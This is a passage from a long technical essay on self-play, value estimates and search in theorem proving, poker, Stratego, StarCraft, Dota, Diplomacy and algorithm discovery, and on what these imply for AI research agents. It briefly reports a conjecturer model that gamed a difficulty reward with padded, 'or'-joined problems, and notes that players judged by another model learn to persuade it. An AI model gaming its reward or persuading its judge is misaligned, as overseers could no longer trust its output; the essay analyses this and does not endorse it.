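Dong and Ma had to guard against artificially hard conjectures, so they removed those with long statements and short proofs and favored those resembling the statements that remained unproved. In a much longer run on 3,323 theorems, Bailey and colleagues rewarded the conjecturer for difficulty alone. More than 80% of its conclusions came to consist of several claims joined by "or", compared with less than 10% of the original theorems. The conclusions also grew to nearly ten times the usual length. The prover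 solved more of these problems, but this didn't help it prove more of the theorems.

Their own method gives the conjecturer a specific unproved theorem and prompts it to write a simpler, related problem. A third copy of the model, the Guide, scores how relevant and how cleanly stated the new problem is. The conjecturer's reward is the Guide's score multiplied by a score for difficulty, so a hard but irrelevant problem gets almost no reward.

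This kept the gains going much longer than in *R-Zero*. After 200 rounds, a 7-billion-parameter model had proved more of the theorems than a 671-billion-parameter model did in four attempts at each, although the smaller model had practiced on those theorems throughout. It also proved almost 10% of the 1,346 theorems that ordinary reinforcement learning never proved. The Guide contributed little, raising the projected final success rate from 65.5% to 67.1%. Showing the conjecturer an unproved theorem mattered more, since a version with neither the theorem nor the Guide did no better than ordinary reinforcement learning.

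### Difficulty and importance in research

Suppose an agent that trains Go programs sets itself questions about experiments, and at first gets each of these right half the time:

| Question | Right after practice | Use in repairing the stalled program |
|---|---|---|
| Which of two identical training runs will happen to end better? | 50% | None |
| Which of two abandoned training methods was faster? | 80% | Little |
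| Does the network misjudge late positions from lost games? | 80% | High |

The reward in *R-Zero* would give all three the maximum score. Rewarding the agent for improvement after practice would rule out the coin toss but not the question about abandoned methods. A question's difficulty depends on the agent's current skill, but its importance depends on what the answer makes possible elsewhere. *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026) similarly objects that, when teaching models to use tools, a solver's confusion does not show whether a question requires a tool.

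Bailey and colleagues base importance on a list of theorems that people want proved. A laboratory could do the same by giving its agent an unsolved problem, such as the stalled program, and rewarding smaller questions that help solve that problem. People would still have to choose the problem.

The Guide's judgment of which smaller questions will help is close to research intuition, but the Guide does not learn from experience. Bailey and colleagues suggest training it to recognize problems that quickly led to a proof of the intended theorem, which would make it something like a value network for questions. This training would need many solved problems, which take much longer to collect when the answers come from experiments instead of Lean proofs.

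### A proposer against a critic

Research can also be set up as a zero-sum contest. Suppose a proposer gives an experiment a 70% chance of success and a critic gives it 40%. After the experiment, each scores the other's squared error minus its own. If the experiment succeeds, the proposer's squared error is 0.09 and the critic's is 0.36, so the proposer scores 0.27. If it fails, the errors are 0.49 and 0.16, so the proposer scores −0.33.

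If the true chance is *p*, the proposer's average gain is

(0.4 − *p*)² − (0.7 − *p*)²

The player whose forecast is closer to the truth therefore wins on average, and a player who always states the true chance cannot lose on average. This restores the fixed target that cooperative self-play lacks. The proposer also has reason to seek experiments that the critic misjudges, which would reveal blind spots like KataGo's. If the two are copies of one model, however, they share most of their blind spots, and neither will expect to win by choosing an experiment they agree on.

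The contest works only because an experiment decides the winner. If a third model decides instead, both players learn to persuade that model. *J-Zero* (2026) trains a judge alongside the questioner and the solver for tasks with no mechanical check, but it relies on a prepared set of preferences. Even with real experiments, the contest rewards accurate forecasts about trivial matters as much as about important ones.

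### Nature and rival laboratories as opponents

Experiments give researchers impartial results, but their difficulty doesn't adjust to the researcher and nothing in nature works to make them fail, so nature doesn't fully replace an opponent. Preparing for the worst possible reply is sensible in Go, but a researcher who planned this way would never run an experiment with a 90% chance of success, because in the worst case it fails. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher known for poker programs, warned in Latent Space's *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations* that the usual kind of self-play leads to "really weird behavior" in fields like mathematics, where such a defensive policy is no longer useful.

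Rival laboratories are more like opponents, since they improve over time and a record set by one becomes the target for the others. Brown attributes human technology to billions of people cooperating and competing over thousands of years, and thinks large populations of AI systems could develop in a similar way. But competition between laboratories is not zero-sum. Two laboratories racing to solve a problem worth 10 produce 10 between them, but they would produce 18 if one worked on a neglected problem worth 8 instead. An agent trained only to beat its rivals would have no incentive to produce the extra 8, and might choose the race if it expected to win.

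## How the recipe fared in poker, StarCraft, Dota and Diplomacy

Several games are closer to research than Go is, because they lack one or more of the conditions that made AlphaZero's recipe work. Players may hide information from each other, a result may depend on thousands of decisions, or more than two sides may compete. Researchers have built programs that match or beat strong human players at many of these games, but each time they had to add to the recipe or drop part of it.

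### Why a poker hand has no value on its own

Go players see the whole board, but poker players can't see each other's cards, so the value of a hand depends on how the opponent plays.

Take a tiny version of poker with a jack, a queen and a king. Two players each put one chip in the pot and receive one card, and the higher card wins. One player holds the queen, and the opponent bets another chip. Calling (matching the bet) gains three chips if the opponent has the jack and loses one if the opponent has the king. The opponent always bets with the king but may also bluff with the jack:

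| How often the opponent bets with the jack | Chance of a king after a bet | Average gain from calling |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 100% | −1 |
| One time in three | 75% | 0 |
| Always | 50% | +1 |

The cards, the pot and the bet are the same in every row. Only the opponent's habits differ.

The value of a move can also depend on how often the player chooses it. *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a version of rock-paper-scissors in which a win counts double if either player chose scissors. The best strategy is to choose rock and paper 40% of the time each and scissors 20%. When both players do this, every choice is worth zero on average. A search that looks up the value of each move, as AlphaZero's does, would find that all three are equal and might choose rock every time. An opponent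 who noticed would always play paper, and the value of rock would drop to −1.

The remedy is to include beliefs in the state. In three-card poker, according to *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026), the state after the first player declines to bet consists of that action and two probability distributions over the three cards, one for each player. A value network given only the action has no well-defined value to estimate. With beliefs included, every state in a two-player zero-sum game has a well-defined value, as in Go. But the state becomes much larger. If each player holds one card from a 52-card deck, it contains 104 probabilities.

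### From DeepStack to ReBeL

*DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017) applied this idea to two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, in which each player has two private cards and five shared cards are revealed during a hand. DeepStack's value network receives the pot size, the shared cards and both players' ranges, which give the probability of each hand a player might hold. The network outputs a value for every possible hand, which Moravčík and colleagues call "a gut feeling of the value of holding any possible private cards".

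When DeepStack has to act, it usually looks ahead to the end of the betting round. It adjusts both players' strategies a thousand times or more, each time towards choices that would have done better. Every adjustment changes the ranges, so the program has to get new values from the network. If the network's error is at most *ε* and the search makes *T* adjustments, then the most that a perfect opponent could gain against DeepStack is less than

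*k*₁*ε* + *k*₂/√*T*

where *k*₁ and *k*₂ depend on the game. More search reduces only the second term. The guarantee also assumes that the search considers every possible bet, whereas DeepStack considers only a few sizes to save time.

Moravčík and colleagues trained the network on random situations with four shared cards rather than on complete games. They generated ten million of these and solved each one approximately to the end, which took over 175 years of processor time in total. They then used this network in a million searches of situations with three shared cards, and trained a second network on the results. As in Go, learning to judge late positions first made earlier ones easier to evaluate.

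In late 2016, 33 professionals from 17 countries played 44,852 hands of poker against DeepStack. It won an average of 0.492 big blinds per hand, the big blind being the larger forced bet that opens each hand. Professionals consider 0.05 a sizable margin, and a player who folded every hand would lose 0.75. Eleven players completed the full 3,000 hands, and DeepStack beat ten of them by a statistically significant margin.

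The value network also made these results easier to interpret. Moravčík and colleagues used its estimates to subtract the effect of lucky cards, which reduced the standard deviation by 85%. Because the number of hands needed for a given precision is proportional to the square of the standard deviation, this correction cuts that number by about 98%. It introduces no bias, because the rules fix the odds of every card. Researchers could use forecasts to correct for luck in laboratory experiments, but they seldom know the odds so exactly.

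DeepStack also resisted a simple program that searches for the best immediate reply. That program won more than 3,000 units per hand against several leading older poker programs but lost at least 350 per hand to DeepStack. The program is a much weaker test than the trained adversary that beat KataGo. Zarick, Pellegrino and colleagues found in *Unlocking the Potential of Deep Counterfactual Value Networks* (2020) that a reimplementation of DeepStack lost to Slumbot, a standard benchmark program. Their improved version, Supremus, beat Slumbot easily, so the method could work well, but its success depended on how it was implemented.

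Two other poker programs succeeded without a value network. In January 2017, Libratus, developed by Tuomas Sandholm and Noam Brown, beat four specialists at the same game by 147 units per hand, with a standard deviation of 39. Libratus solved a simplified version of poker in advance and recalculated its strategy near the end of each hand. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts how its successor, Pluribus, defeated professionals at six-player poker. Where its search stops, Pluribus lets each player choose from several ready-made strategies for the rest of the hand and calculates the average result. The value of a position therefore depends explicitly on who plays it out, as the value of a research project depends on who continues it.

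Brown and colleagues returned to AlphaZero's loop with ReBeL. It searches a few moves ahead from a belief state, adds the resulting values to its training data, then repeats from one of the belief states it reached until the hand ends. In a simplified form of hold'em, a value network trained through self-play worked well, but one trained on random beliefs learned nothing useful. ReBeL beat Dong Kim, a leading specialist, by 165 thousandths of a big blind per hand over 7,500 hands, with a standard deviation of 69.

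In a real match, ReBeL has no access to the opponent's strategy, and even a small error in its estimate can lead to large losses. In the rock-paper-scissors example, a player who believes that the opponent chooses rock 40.01% of the time and paper 39.99% may play paper every time. An opponent who knows this will choose scissors and win double. To avoid this, ReBeL bases its move on a randomly chosen step of its search, so its choices average out to a safe mixture.

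### Stratego and the limits of tracking beliefs

In the board game Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces of different ranks and tries to capture the opponent's flag. A piece's rank stays hidden until the piece meets an enemy. Each player has about 10⁶⁶ possible starting arrangements, far too many to give each one a probability, while poker has about 10³ possible pairs of private cards.

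Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues therefore gave up search in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022). Their program, DeepNash, chooses a move with one pass through a network, followed by a filter that removes unlikely moves and obvious mistakes. It uses its value estimates during training to judge which moves led to better results than expected.

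Plain self-play can go round in circles in Stratego, as it does in rock-paper-scissors. DeepNash counteracts this with a penalty for departing from a reference policy. If an action has probability *π*(*a*) under the current policy and *π*ref(*a*) under the reference, the player's reward falls by

*η* log[*π*(*a*)/*π*ref(*a*)]

and the opponent's rises by the same amount. With this penalty, play settles down. The settled policy becomes the new reference, and the process repeats.

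Perolat and colleagues illustrate the method with a game in which two players each show heads or tails. One wins if the coins match and the other if they differ. With a reference policy that shows heads 99.9% of the time, play settles at 89.6% heads for one player and 26.3% for the other. Further repetitions bring both players to 50%, which neither can improve on.

DeepNash, trained without human games, won 42 of 50 ranked matches on the Gravon games website and placed third in the site's all-time ranking. This shows that a single pass through a network can provide a lot of judgment even when much of the position is hidden.

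A later program, Ataraxos, used search again. Slashdot's *AI Has Finally Learned To Play Stratego* (2026) attributes its advantage to a second network that estimates the ranks of hidden pieces. The program samples plausible arrangements rather than tracking all 10⁶⁶ possibilities, then simulates the consequences of its candidate moves and compares the results.

AtaraxosAI's *Ataraxos vs. Pim Niemeijer* records the program's series against Niemeijer, a four-time Stratego world champion. Ataraxos won 15 games, drew 4 and lost 1. Its strategy stayed fixed, so Niemeijer could look for weaknesses from game to game. According to InternetUA's *ШІ Ataraxos переміг багаторазового чемпіона світу зі Stratego* (2026), Ataraxos also won 38 of 40 games against challengers at the 2025 world championship.

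Ataraxos trained on 163 million games, while DeepNash trained on about 34 times as many. Its developers also changed the training method to make large adjustments early in training and smaller ones later, so the results do not show how much of the improvement came from search. Strong players noticed its distinct style. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (2025) reports that it used some bluffs sparingly but tried others that people consider far too risky.

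### StarCraft II: human games and a league

StarCraft II is a video game in which players gather resources, build armies and fight in real time on a map they can only partly see. A game takes thousands of actions, each chosen from about 10²⁶ possibilities. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, by Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, describes DeepMind's program AlphaStar. It plays without tree search because looking ahead with an imperfect model of the game would be unreliable.

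Self-play from random weights also did badly. A program that has learned to fight with ground units does worse when it first tries aircraft, and it is very unlikely to find a good air strategy by chance because that takes a precise sequence of thousands of steps. DeepMind therefore trained AlphaStar to imitate 971,000 human games before self-play began. Later training penalized AlphaStar for departing from the imitation policy and sometimes rewarded it for following a strategy from a human game. Imitation alone put it above 84% of ranked players. In a smaller experiment, AlphaStar reached an Elo rating of 1,540 with all these uses of human data, but only 149 with no human data.

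To prevent training from going round in circles, DeepMind replaced simple self-play with a league of three kinds of agent:

- Main agents play against themselves and past members of the league, especially those that beat them.
- Main exploiters train against the main agents to find their weaknesses.
- League exploiters look for strategies that beat the whole league.

If a main agent wins a share *x* of its games against a past opponent, its chance of meeting that opponent again is proportional to (1 − *x*)^*p*. With *p* = 2, an opponent it beats 90% of the time has a weight of 0.01 and one it beats 20% of the time has 0.64, so the agent plays the harder opponent 64 times as often.

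In tests, simple self-play gave almost the same Elo rating as a mixture of self-play and past opponents, 1,519 versus 1,540. But an agent trained only by self-play won 46% of games against the past version that was hardest for it to beat, compared with about 70% for the mixture. Adding both kinds of exploiter raised the main agents' rating to 1,824. Like the adversary that beat KataGo, the exploiters look for weaknesses, but they do so throughout training.

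AlphaStar needs its value network only during training, when the network receives the opponent's observations as well as AlphaStar's own. This makes its estimates less noisy. In a smaller experiment, removing the opponent's observations reduced the win rate from 82% to 22%. Similarly, a model that assigns credit to decisions in finished research projects might benefit from facts that emerged later, such as whether an assumption was correct, even though the agent that plans new projects won't have such facts.

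AlphaStar reached Grandmaster, the highest human league, with all three of the game's races, and ranked above 99.8% of players. It played anonymously, so these games do not show how it would fare against people who could study it. Training its 12 agents took 32 specialized chips per agent for 44 days, or almost 17,000 chip-days.

Some games of this kind can be played well with much simpler methods. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to play a real-time strategy game with hidden information, using plain self-play and a reward based only on winning or losing. After seven days of training on four graphics processors, the agent beat the two strongest human players by 189 games to 67 and 32 to 18. But Generals.io is simpler than StarCraft, so this doesn't mean that AlphaStar could have succeeded without learning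 from human games.

### Dota 2: learning before the game ends

In Dota 2, two teams of five heroes try to destroy each other's base, and each team sees only the area near its own units and buildings. OpenAI's program, OpenAI Five, makes around 20,000 decisions in a game of about 45 minutes, compared with about 150 moves in a game of Go. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman et al., 2019) describes how the program was trained by self-play, with 80% of games against its current version and 20% against earlier ones.

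A single reward at the end would give little guidance about so many decisions, so the team added rewards for what players generally regard as progress. Winning earned 5 points, destroying an outer tower earned 2.25, and losing a hero subtracted 1. To keep the game zero-sum, the team subtracted the average reward of the opposing heroes. These extra rewards added human knowledge to the training, but they may not have been strictly necessary. In a small test with rewards only for winning or losing, the program learned far more slowly but still learned to beat a hand-coded opponent consistently.

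The value estimate let the system learn before a game ended. OpenAI's machines sent games to the training system in pieces of about 30 seconds, and the estimate at the end of each piece stood in for the rewards still to come. Early in the project, the machines had sent only complete games, which were hours old when they arrived and often useless or harmful for training. Sutskever, who co-wrote the paper, later described a similar use of value estimates for long problems in mathematics and coding.

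The program looks about 1/(1 − *γ*) steps ahead, where the discount factor *γ* is the weight of a reward one step later relative to an immediate one. With 0.133 seconds per step and *γ* = 0.9993, this horizon is about three minutes. Extending it to between 6 and 12 minutes improved an already skilled program, so the program could learn from consequences thousands of decisions later.

OpenAI Five used its learned value function to search in one part of the game, the draft before play begins, when the teams take turns choosing heroes. With 17 heroes available, there are 4,900,896 possible pairs of teams, few enough to estimate the chance of winning for each in advance. A program could then work backwards through the choices, as in tic-tac-toe.

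The full game has 117 heroes, and OpenAI also excluded items that let a player control several units. Handwritten rules bought items and chose which abilities to improve. Under these restrictions, OpenAI Five beat the world champions, OG, by two games to none in April 2019. It then won 99.4% of 7,257 public games, or 99.0% if the 3,140 games that human players abandoned are excluded. Twenty-nine teams won a total of 42 games against it, but nobody found a weakness that could be exploited as reliably as KataGo's.

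Unlike Go, Dota changed during training, because its publisher kept releasing new versions. OpenAI modified the network to fit new rules and features more than 20 times instead of starting over. A new network trained only under the final conditions used about a fifth of the computing and won over 98% of its games against the old one. Adapting the old network was practical, but it apparently left OpenAI Five weaker than it could have been. The same could happen to a research model trained through years of changing methods.

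OpenAI (2019) estimates that OpenAI Five played the equivalent of 45,000 years of Dota in ten months, and acknowledges that gathering that much experience can be impractical outside a simulation.

### Diplomacy: a game with other people's conventions

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete for 34 supply centers on a map of Europe. They move simultaneously and need one another's help to advance. In the no-press version, players can't talk, so they have to offer alliances through their moves, such as by supporting a neighbor's army.

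*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) reports that a program called DORA, which learned by self-play alone, became superhuman in a two-player version of the game but played poorly in the full version with anyone other than copies of itself. As in the lever game, the copies could settle on conventions that nobody else shared. A person might ignore a move that a copy would treat as an offer of alliance, or might respond to it with an attack.

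Meta's researchers therefore tied self-play to a model that predicts human moves. In the simplest form of their method, if people choose move *a* with probability *τ*(*a*) and the program estimates its value as *Q*(*a*), the program plays it with a probability proportional to

*τ*(*a*) × exp(*Q*(*a*)/*λ*)

A large *λ* keeps the program close to human play, and a small one lets it follow its own estimates. Suppose people choose move A 80% of the time, B 19.9% and C 0.1%, and the program values them at 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6:

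| *λ* | Move A | Move B | Move C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 77% | 23% | 0.1% |
| 0.05 | 34% | 63% | 2% |
| 0.01 | 0% | 1% | 99% |

At *λ* = 0.05, the program gets most of the benefit of B and almost never plays C. That avoids most of the risk if C's high value depends on a convention that only the program's copies know, but it also means missing C if it is a brilliant move that people have overlooked.

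Two versions of the resulting program, Diplodocus, played in a 200-game no-press tournament with 62 human participants. Both had a higher average score than every person who played more than two games, and they ranked first and third by Elo rating.

Later in 2022, Meta introduced Cicero, which also negotiates in writing. Cicero predicts the other players' moves from the board and the conversation, then plans its own, again keeping them close to human play. A language model writes messages that fit the plan. In 40 anonymous online games, Cicero scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game. Self-play could not have taught it to negotiate in English, because nothing about playing against copies of itself would lead it to a language that people speak.

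Programs trained with copies of themselves can sometimes work with people. OpenAI found that OpenAI Five could play Dota alongside human teammates without being trained to do so. Dota teammates win or lose together, whereas a Diplomacy player has to work out whom to trust.

### Which of these obstacles matter for research

| Game and program | What Go had and this game lacks | What replaced it | Role of the value estimate | Cost |
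|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poker: DeepStack | Visible positions | Ranges of hands | Ends the search early | Over 175 processor-years for one of its networks |
| Poker: ReBeL | Visible positions | Self-play and search over beliefs | Ends the search early | Up to 1,024 graphics processors generating data |
| Stratego: DeepNash | A manageable set of possible positions | Self-play with a changing reference policy, no search | Training only | About 5.5 billion games |
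| Stratego: Ataraxos | A manageable set of possible positions | A network that guesses hidden pieces | Search compares simulated results | 163 million games |
| StarCraft II: AlphaStar | Visible positions and reliable search | Human games and a league | Training only | Almost 17,000 chip-days |
| Dota 2: OpenAI Five | Visible positions and short games | Extra rewards and far more experience | Training and choice of heroes | 45,000 years of play |
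| Diplomacy: Diplodocus and Cicero | A single opponent with opposed interests | A tie to human play | Planning moves | A large archive of human games |

Hidden information is probably the least serious of these obstacles for research. Much about nature is unknown, but no opponent is hiding it to mislead the researcher. Whether a hypothesis is true doesn't depend on how often a laboratory bets on it, so the laboratory needs only a probability for the hypothesis, without the circular reasoning of poker. It would need that reasoning in a race against a rival that conceals its progress.

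Long horizons matter more. In Dota, a value estimate could link a decision to consequences thousands of steps later, but it was accurate only because so many games had been played to the end. The 45,000 years of play used in training amount to about 500 million games at 45 minutes each. If 1,000 research agents each finished a project every week, they would need almost 10,000 years to complete that many projects.

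Dependence on other people matters most when choosing what to work on. Winning games can show that a new method for training Go programs works, but a new concept or research direction succeeds only if others take it up. Agents that learned by proposing ideas to their own copies might develop a taste that no researcher shares, just as DORA developed a taste in moves that human players didn't share. Training them on human judgments, as with Scientific Judge, would reduce this risk but would also suppress ideas like move C. A few hundred games against people can show whether a Diplomacy program has the right balance between self-play and imitating people, but the same test for a research direction could take decades.

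All of these programs also had a simulator and a final score. Even when Dota's rules changed, OpenAI could run the new version on thousands of machines and see who won. The newer programs need fewer chips but rely on simulation just as heavily. Straka and colleagues' simulator for Generals.io produces over 40 million frames per second on a single graphics processor.

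## Algorithm discovery as a single-player game

Some research problems have a simulator and a final score as exact as a game's. Algebra shows whether a method for multiplying matrices is correct, and a computer can test a short sorting program on every possible order of its inputs. DeepMind turned both problems into single-player games and trained versions of AlphaZero on them.

### Strassen's seven products

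A matrix is a grid of numbers. Multiplying two 2×2 matrices in the usual way takes eight multiplications:

```
a b     e f     ae+bg  af+bh
c d  ×  g h  =  ce+dg  cf+dh
```

In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found a method that needs only seven:

| Product | Add it to | Subtract it from |
|---|---|---|
| *m*₁ = (a + d)(e + h) | top left, bottom right | – |
| *m*₂ = (c + d)e | bottom left | bottom right |
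| *m*₃ = a(f − h) | top right, bottom right | – |
| *m*₄ = d(g − e) | top left, bottom left | – |
| *m*₅ = (a + b)h | top right | top left |
| *m*₆ = (c − a)(e + f) | bottom right | – |
| *m*₇ = (b − d)(g + h) | top left | – |

The top right entry, for example, is *m*₃ + *m*₅ = af − ah + ah + bh = af + bh. The method uses more additions, but it saves work on large matrices because the letters can themselves stand for matrices. Applying it twice to 4×4 matrices takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications instead of 64, and each further doubling of the size increases the count by a factor of 7 instead of 8.

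### AlphaTensor's game

*Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning* (Fawzi, Balog and colleagues, 2022) describes AlphaTensor, a program that searches for faster ways to multiply matrices. It works with a tensor, here a three-dimensional table of numbers. For 2×2 matrices the table has 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 cells, one for each combination of an entry from the first matrix, an entry from the second and an entry of the result. A cell contains 1 if the product of the two matrix entries is one of the terms added to get that result entry, and 0 otherwise, so the table has eight 1s.

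Each of Strassen's products corresponds to a rank-one term, a table that three short lists of coefficients determine. The lists *u* and *v* give the weights of the entries from the two matrices, *w* shows where the product goes, and each cell is the product of one number from each list. Strassen's seven terms add up to the original table. The game is to find such a set of terms:

- The state is the part of the table that remains.
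- A move is a choice of *u*, *v* and *w*. The game subtracts the resulting term from the table.
- The game ends when every cell is zero or the player reaches a move limit.
- Each move costs 1 point. A player who runs out of moves also pays a penalty, an upper bound on the number of terms still needed.

A completed game is automatically a correct algorithm, with one multiplication per move.

Suppose the first move is *m*₃. It removes the 1 for af in the top right but leaves three unwanted numbers elsewhere, so the table has ten nonzero cells instead of eight. A player who judged positions by counting nonzero cells would reject this move, even though it begins a seven-move solution. AlphaTensor's value network estimates how many moves remain. Because one good algorithm is enough, its search favors positions with a chance of an excellent result over those with a good average. If one position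 always leads to 49 multiplications and another leads to 47 a tenth of the time and 52 otherwise, the second is more worth exploring, despite its worse average of 51.5.

For 4×4 matrices in arithmetic modulo 2, where the only numbers are 0 and 1 and 1 + 1 = 0, each of the three lists in a move has 16 entries, so there are about 2⁴⁸ ≈ 3 × 10¹⁴ possible moves. Fawzi and colleagues had the network propose a sample of moves for the search to consider. They also added two sources of practice.

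The first was a set of five million made-up examples. Splitting a given table into few terms is hard, but adding up random terms is easy and produces a table with a known solution. Training on both these examples and real games worked much better than training on either alone, even though random tables have different properties from the real ones.

The second was to rewrite the problem in about 100,000 other coordinate systems, or bases. A solution in any of them converts back into a solution of the original, so AlphaTensor could play many different-looking games and had to succeed in only one.

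### How much of the gain needed learning

After about a week of training, AlphaTensor had reduced the number of multiplications for 4×4 matrices modulo 2 from 49 to 47, the first improvement on Strassen's method for that size. It also found thousands of new algorithms that only matched earlier records.

Within a month of AlphaTensor's publication, Kauers and Moosbauer (2022), in *The FBHHRBNRSSSHK-Algorithm for Multiplication in Z_2^{5×5}*, reduced the number of multiplications for 5×5 matrices modulo 2 from AlphaTensor's 96 to 95. They also started from the schoolbook method for 4×4 matrices, which uses 64 multiplications, and found a 47-multiplication method different from AlphaTensor's.

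Their approach, which Kauers and Moosbauer (2022), in *Flip Graphs for Matrix Multiplication*, explain in full, uses no neural network. It starts from a complete, correct algorithm and repeatedly rewrites two terms that share a factor:

*A*⊗*B*⊗*C* + *A*⊗*B*′⊗*C*′ = *A*⊗(*B* + *B*′)⊗*C* + *A*⊗*B*′⊗(*C*′ − *C*)

Here *A*⊗*B*⊗*C* is the term with *A*, *B* and *C* as its three lists. The rewriting, called a flip, leaves the total and the number of terms unchanged. But after many random flips, a term may become unnecessary. For example, the last term vanishes if *C* and *C*′ are equal.

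| Matrices | Arithmetic | Before AlphaTensor | AlphaTensor | Kauers and Moosbauer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3×3 | ordinary | 23 | 23 | 23 |
| 4×4 | ordinary | 49 | 49 | 49 |
| 4×4 | modulo 2 | 49 | 47 | 47 |
| 4×4 by 4×5 | modulo 2 | 64 | 63 | 60 |
| 4×5 by 5×5 | ordinary | 80 | 76 | 76 |
| 5×5 | ordinary | 98 | 98 | 97 |
| 5×5 | modulo 2 | 98 | 96 | 95 |

The last row is the best evidence that learning contributed something. Random flips starting from the schoolbook method got no lower than 97 multiplications, but starting from AlphaTensor's solution they reached 95 within seconds. In the other rows, random flips did at least as well without AlphaTensor's solution.

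Later gains came largely from better and faster random search. By 2026 the record for 5×5 matrices modulo 2 was 93 multiplications. *GPU-Accelerated Search for Fast Matrix Multiplication over F₂* (Medley, Gokul and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that makes over a billion random steps per second on one graphics processor. Starting from the schoolbook method, it found a 47-multiplication method for 4×4 matrices in all ten runs, after 40 seconds on average. It also cut the record for 7×7 matrices from 248 to 245. The program does this without estimating how promising an algorithm is. Comparing its speed with AlphaTensor's week isn't quite fair, since AlphaTensor learned to handle many sizes at once and ran on older chips.

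### AlphaDev's game

*Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning* (Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues, 2023) applied the same idea to short sorting programs that larger programs call repeatedly. Their system, AlphaDev, writes in assembly, the low-level instructions that a processor carries out. Each move adds one instruction. The state is the program so far and the contents of memory after running it on test inputs. The reward is higher when more outputs are correct and when the program is faster or, in some experiments, shorter.

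AlphaDev makes separate value estimates for correctness and speed. Separating them helped substantially when the goal was actual running speed, which is slow and noisy to measure. Because the search relied on the speed estimate, Mankowitz and colleagues had to time less than 0.002% of the programs AlphaDev generated.

The best human program for sorting three numbers had 18 instructions, and AlphaDev's had 17. AlphaDev matched the human program's 28 instructions for four numbers and reduced the count from 46 to 42 for five. One saving came from removing a redundant comparison. If an earlier step guarantees that B is no larger than C, the smallest of A, B and C is the smaller of A and B. For programs that accept up to five numbers, AlphaDev cut the length from 115 instructions to 63, but when it optimized for measured speed instead, its program was only about 6% faster than the human one.

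The LLVM project, which maintains widely used programming tools, added the results to its standard C++ sorting library. The new code was up to 70% faster on sequences of five numbers and about 1.7% faster on sequences of more than 250,000. Little of the 70% can come from the new discoveries, because the version for five numbers had 43 instructions, only three fewer than the best human one. Mankowitz and colleagues also credit the absence of branches (points where a program chooses between paths), but their human benchmarks had no branches either.

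The AlphaDev team also tested whether learning was necessary by replacing it with a random search that edits programs and usually keeps the improvements. Starting from scratch, this search failed to find the best programs. Starting from a good human program, it matched AlphaDev at sorting three, four and five numbers, with less computation. AlphaDev did better on programs with branches, where length doesn't predict speed well. The random search had to optimize for length because timing every edit would have taken too long, so AlphaDev's advantage on these programs may come as much from its fast estimate of speed as from better search.

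### AlphaEvolve and its successors

Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, kept the automatic score but replaced the specially trained network with language models. The system improves computer programs in a loop:

1. A person writes a function that scores programs, supplies a complete but possibly crude starting program, and marks the parts that may change.
2. AlphaEvolve picks a program from its database and shows it to a language model, along with earlier attempts and their scores.
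3. The model proposes changes.
4. The computer runs the new program and scores it, often on easy tests first to weed out failures.
5. Promising programs enter the database, and the loop repeats.

The language model acts like a policy network by suggesting plausible changes. No component predicts how much a program could still improve. Instead, the database keeps a varied population of programs, so one that is not yet the best can still become the parent of a better one.

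For 4×4 matrices with complex numbers, AlphaEvolve found a method with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Strassen's. The forum thread *New 4x4 algorithm found* points out that the method also works for real numbers. AlphaTensor's 47-multiplication method does not. Kauers and Moosbauer found at least 100,000 methods with 47 multiplications, but could not extend any of them beyond arithmetic modulo 2. AlphaEvolve found its 48-multiplication method indirectly, by evolving a program that searches for algorithms. It improved the records for 14 matrix sizes in all. On more than 50 problems from other areas of mathematics, it matched the best known result in about 75% of cases and beat it in about 20%.

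Better language models reduced trial and error. FunSearch, DeepMind's earlier system of this kind, needed millions of proposals from small models, while AlphaEvolve needs thousands. Open versions soon followed, including *CodeEvolve* (2025), which equals or beats AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine problems. In 2026, Shirobokov, Jaderberg and Babbush combined teams of agents with machine-checked proofs to improve quantum algorithms for chemistry and fusion research (*Finding faster quantum algorithms with agents and formal verification*).

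The largest advance in matrix multiplication came from a general model and applies to matrices of every size. If the number of multiplications needed for two *n* × *n* matrices grows as *n*^*ω*, Strassen's method gives *ω* ≈ 2.81 and AlphaTensor's 47-multiplication method gives 2.78. Mathematicians had already lowered *ω* to about 2.37 by other methods. In 2026 an OpenAI system reached 9/4, or 2.25. *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) sets out the method. On November 24 OpenAI released a partly machine-checked proof that no algorithm can do better. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) explains that if the proof holds, the long-standing conjecture that *ω* is 2 is false.

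### When scoring is cheap

AlphaTensor needed a value network partly because of how its game was designed. Halfway through a game, the player has a partial list of terms and a leftover table, and it is hard to tell from the table how many more terms are needed. In Kauers and Moosbauer's version, every state is a working algorithm, and its exact score is its number of terms. This count is not a true value function, because two algorithms with 50 terms can be very different distances from one with 49. But when a step takes a billionth of a second, trying many paths from many starting points is a good substitute for knowing which algorithm is closer.

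A value network is therefore much less important when scoring takes little compute, at least if the search can move between complete solutions. Prediction is still useful in cases like AlphaDev, whose programs were easy to check for correctness but slow to time. AlphaEvolve can use about 100 hours of computing to evaluate one candidate, and a search that tries thousands of such candidates would benefit from a good forecast, as LM2LM did. Most research is closer to that case than to flipping terms.

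### What people supplied before the game began

| System | Problem | Encoding | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaTensor | Multiply small matrices | Terms with coefficients from a fixed set, such as −2 to 2 | Number of terms |
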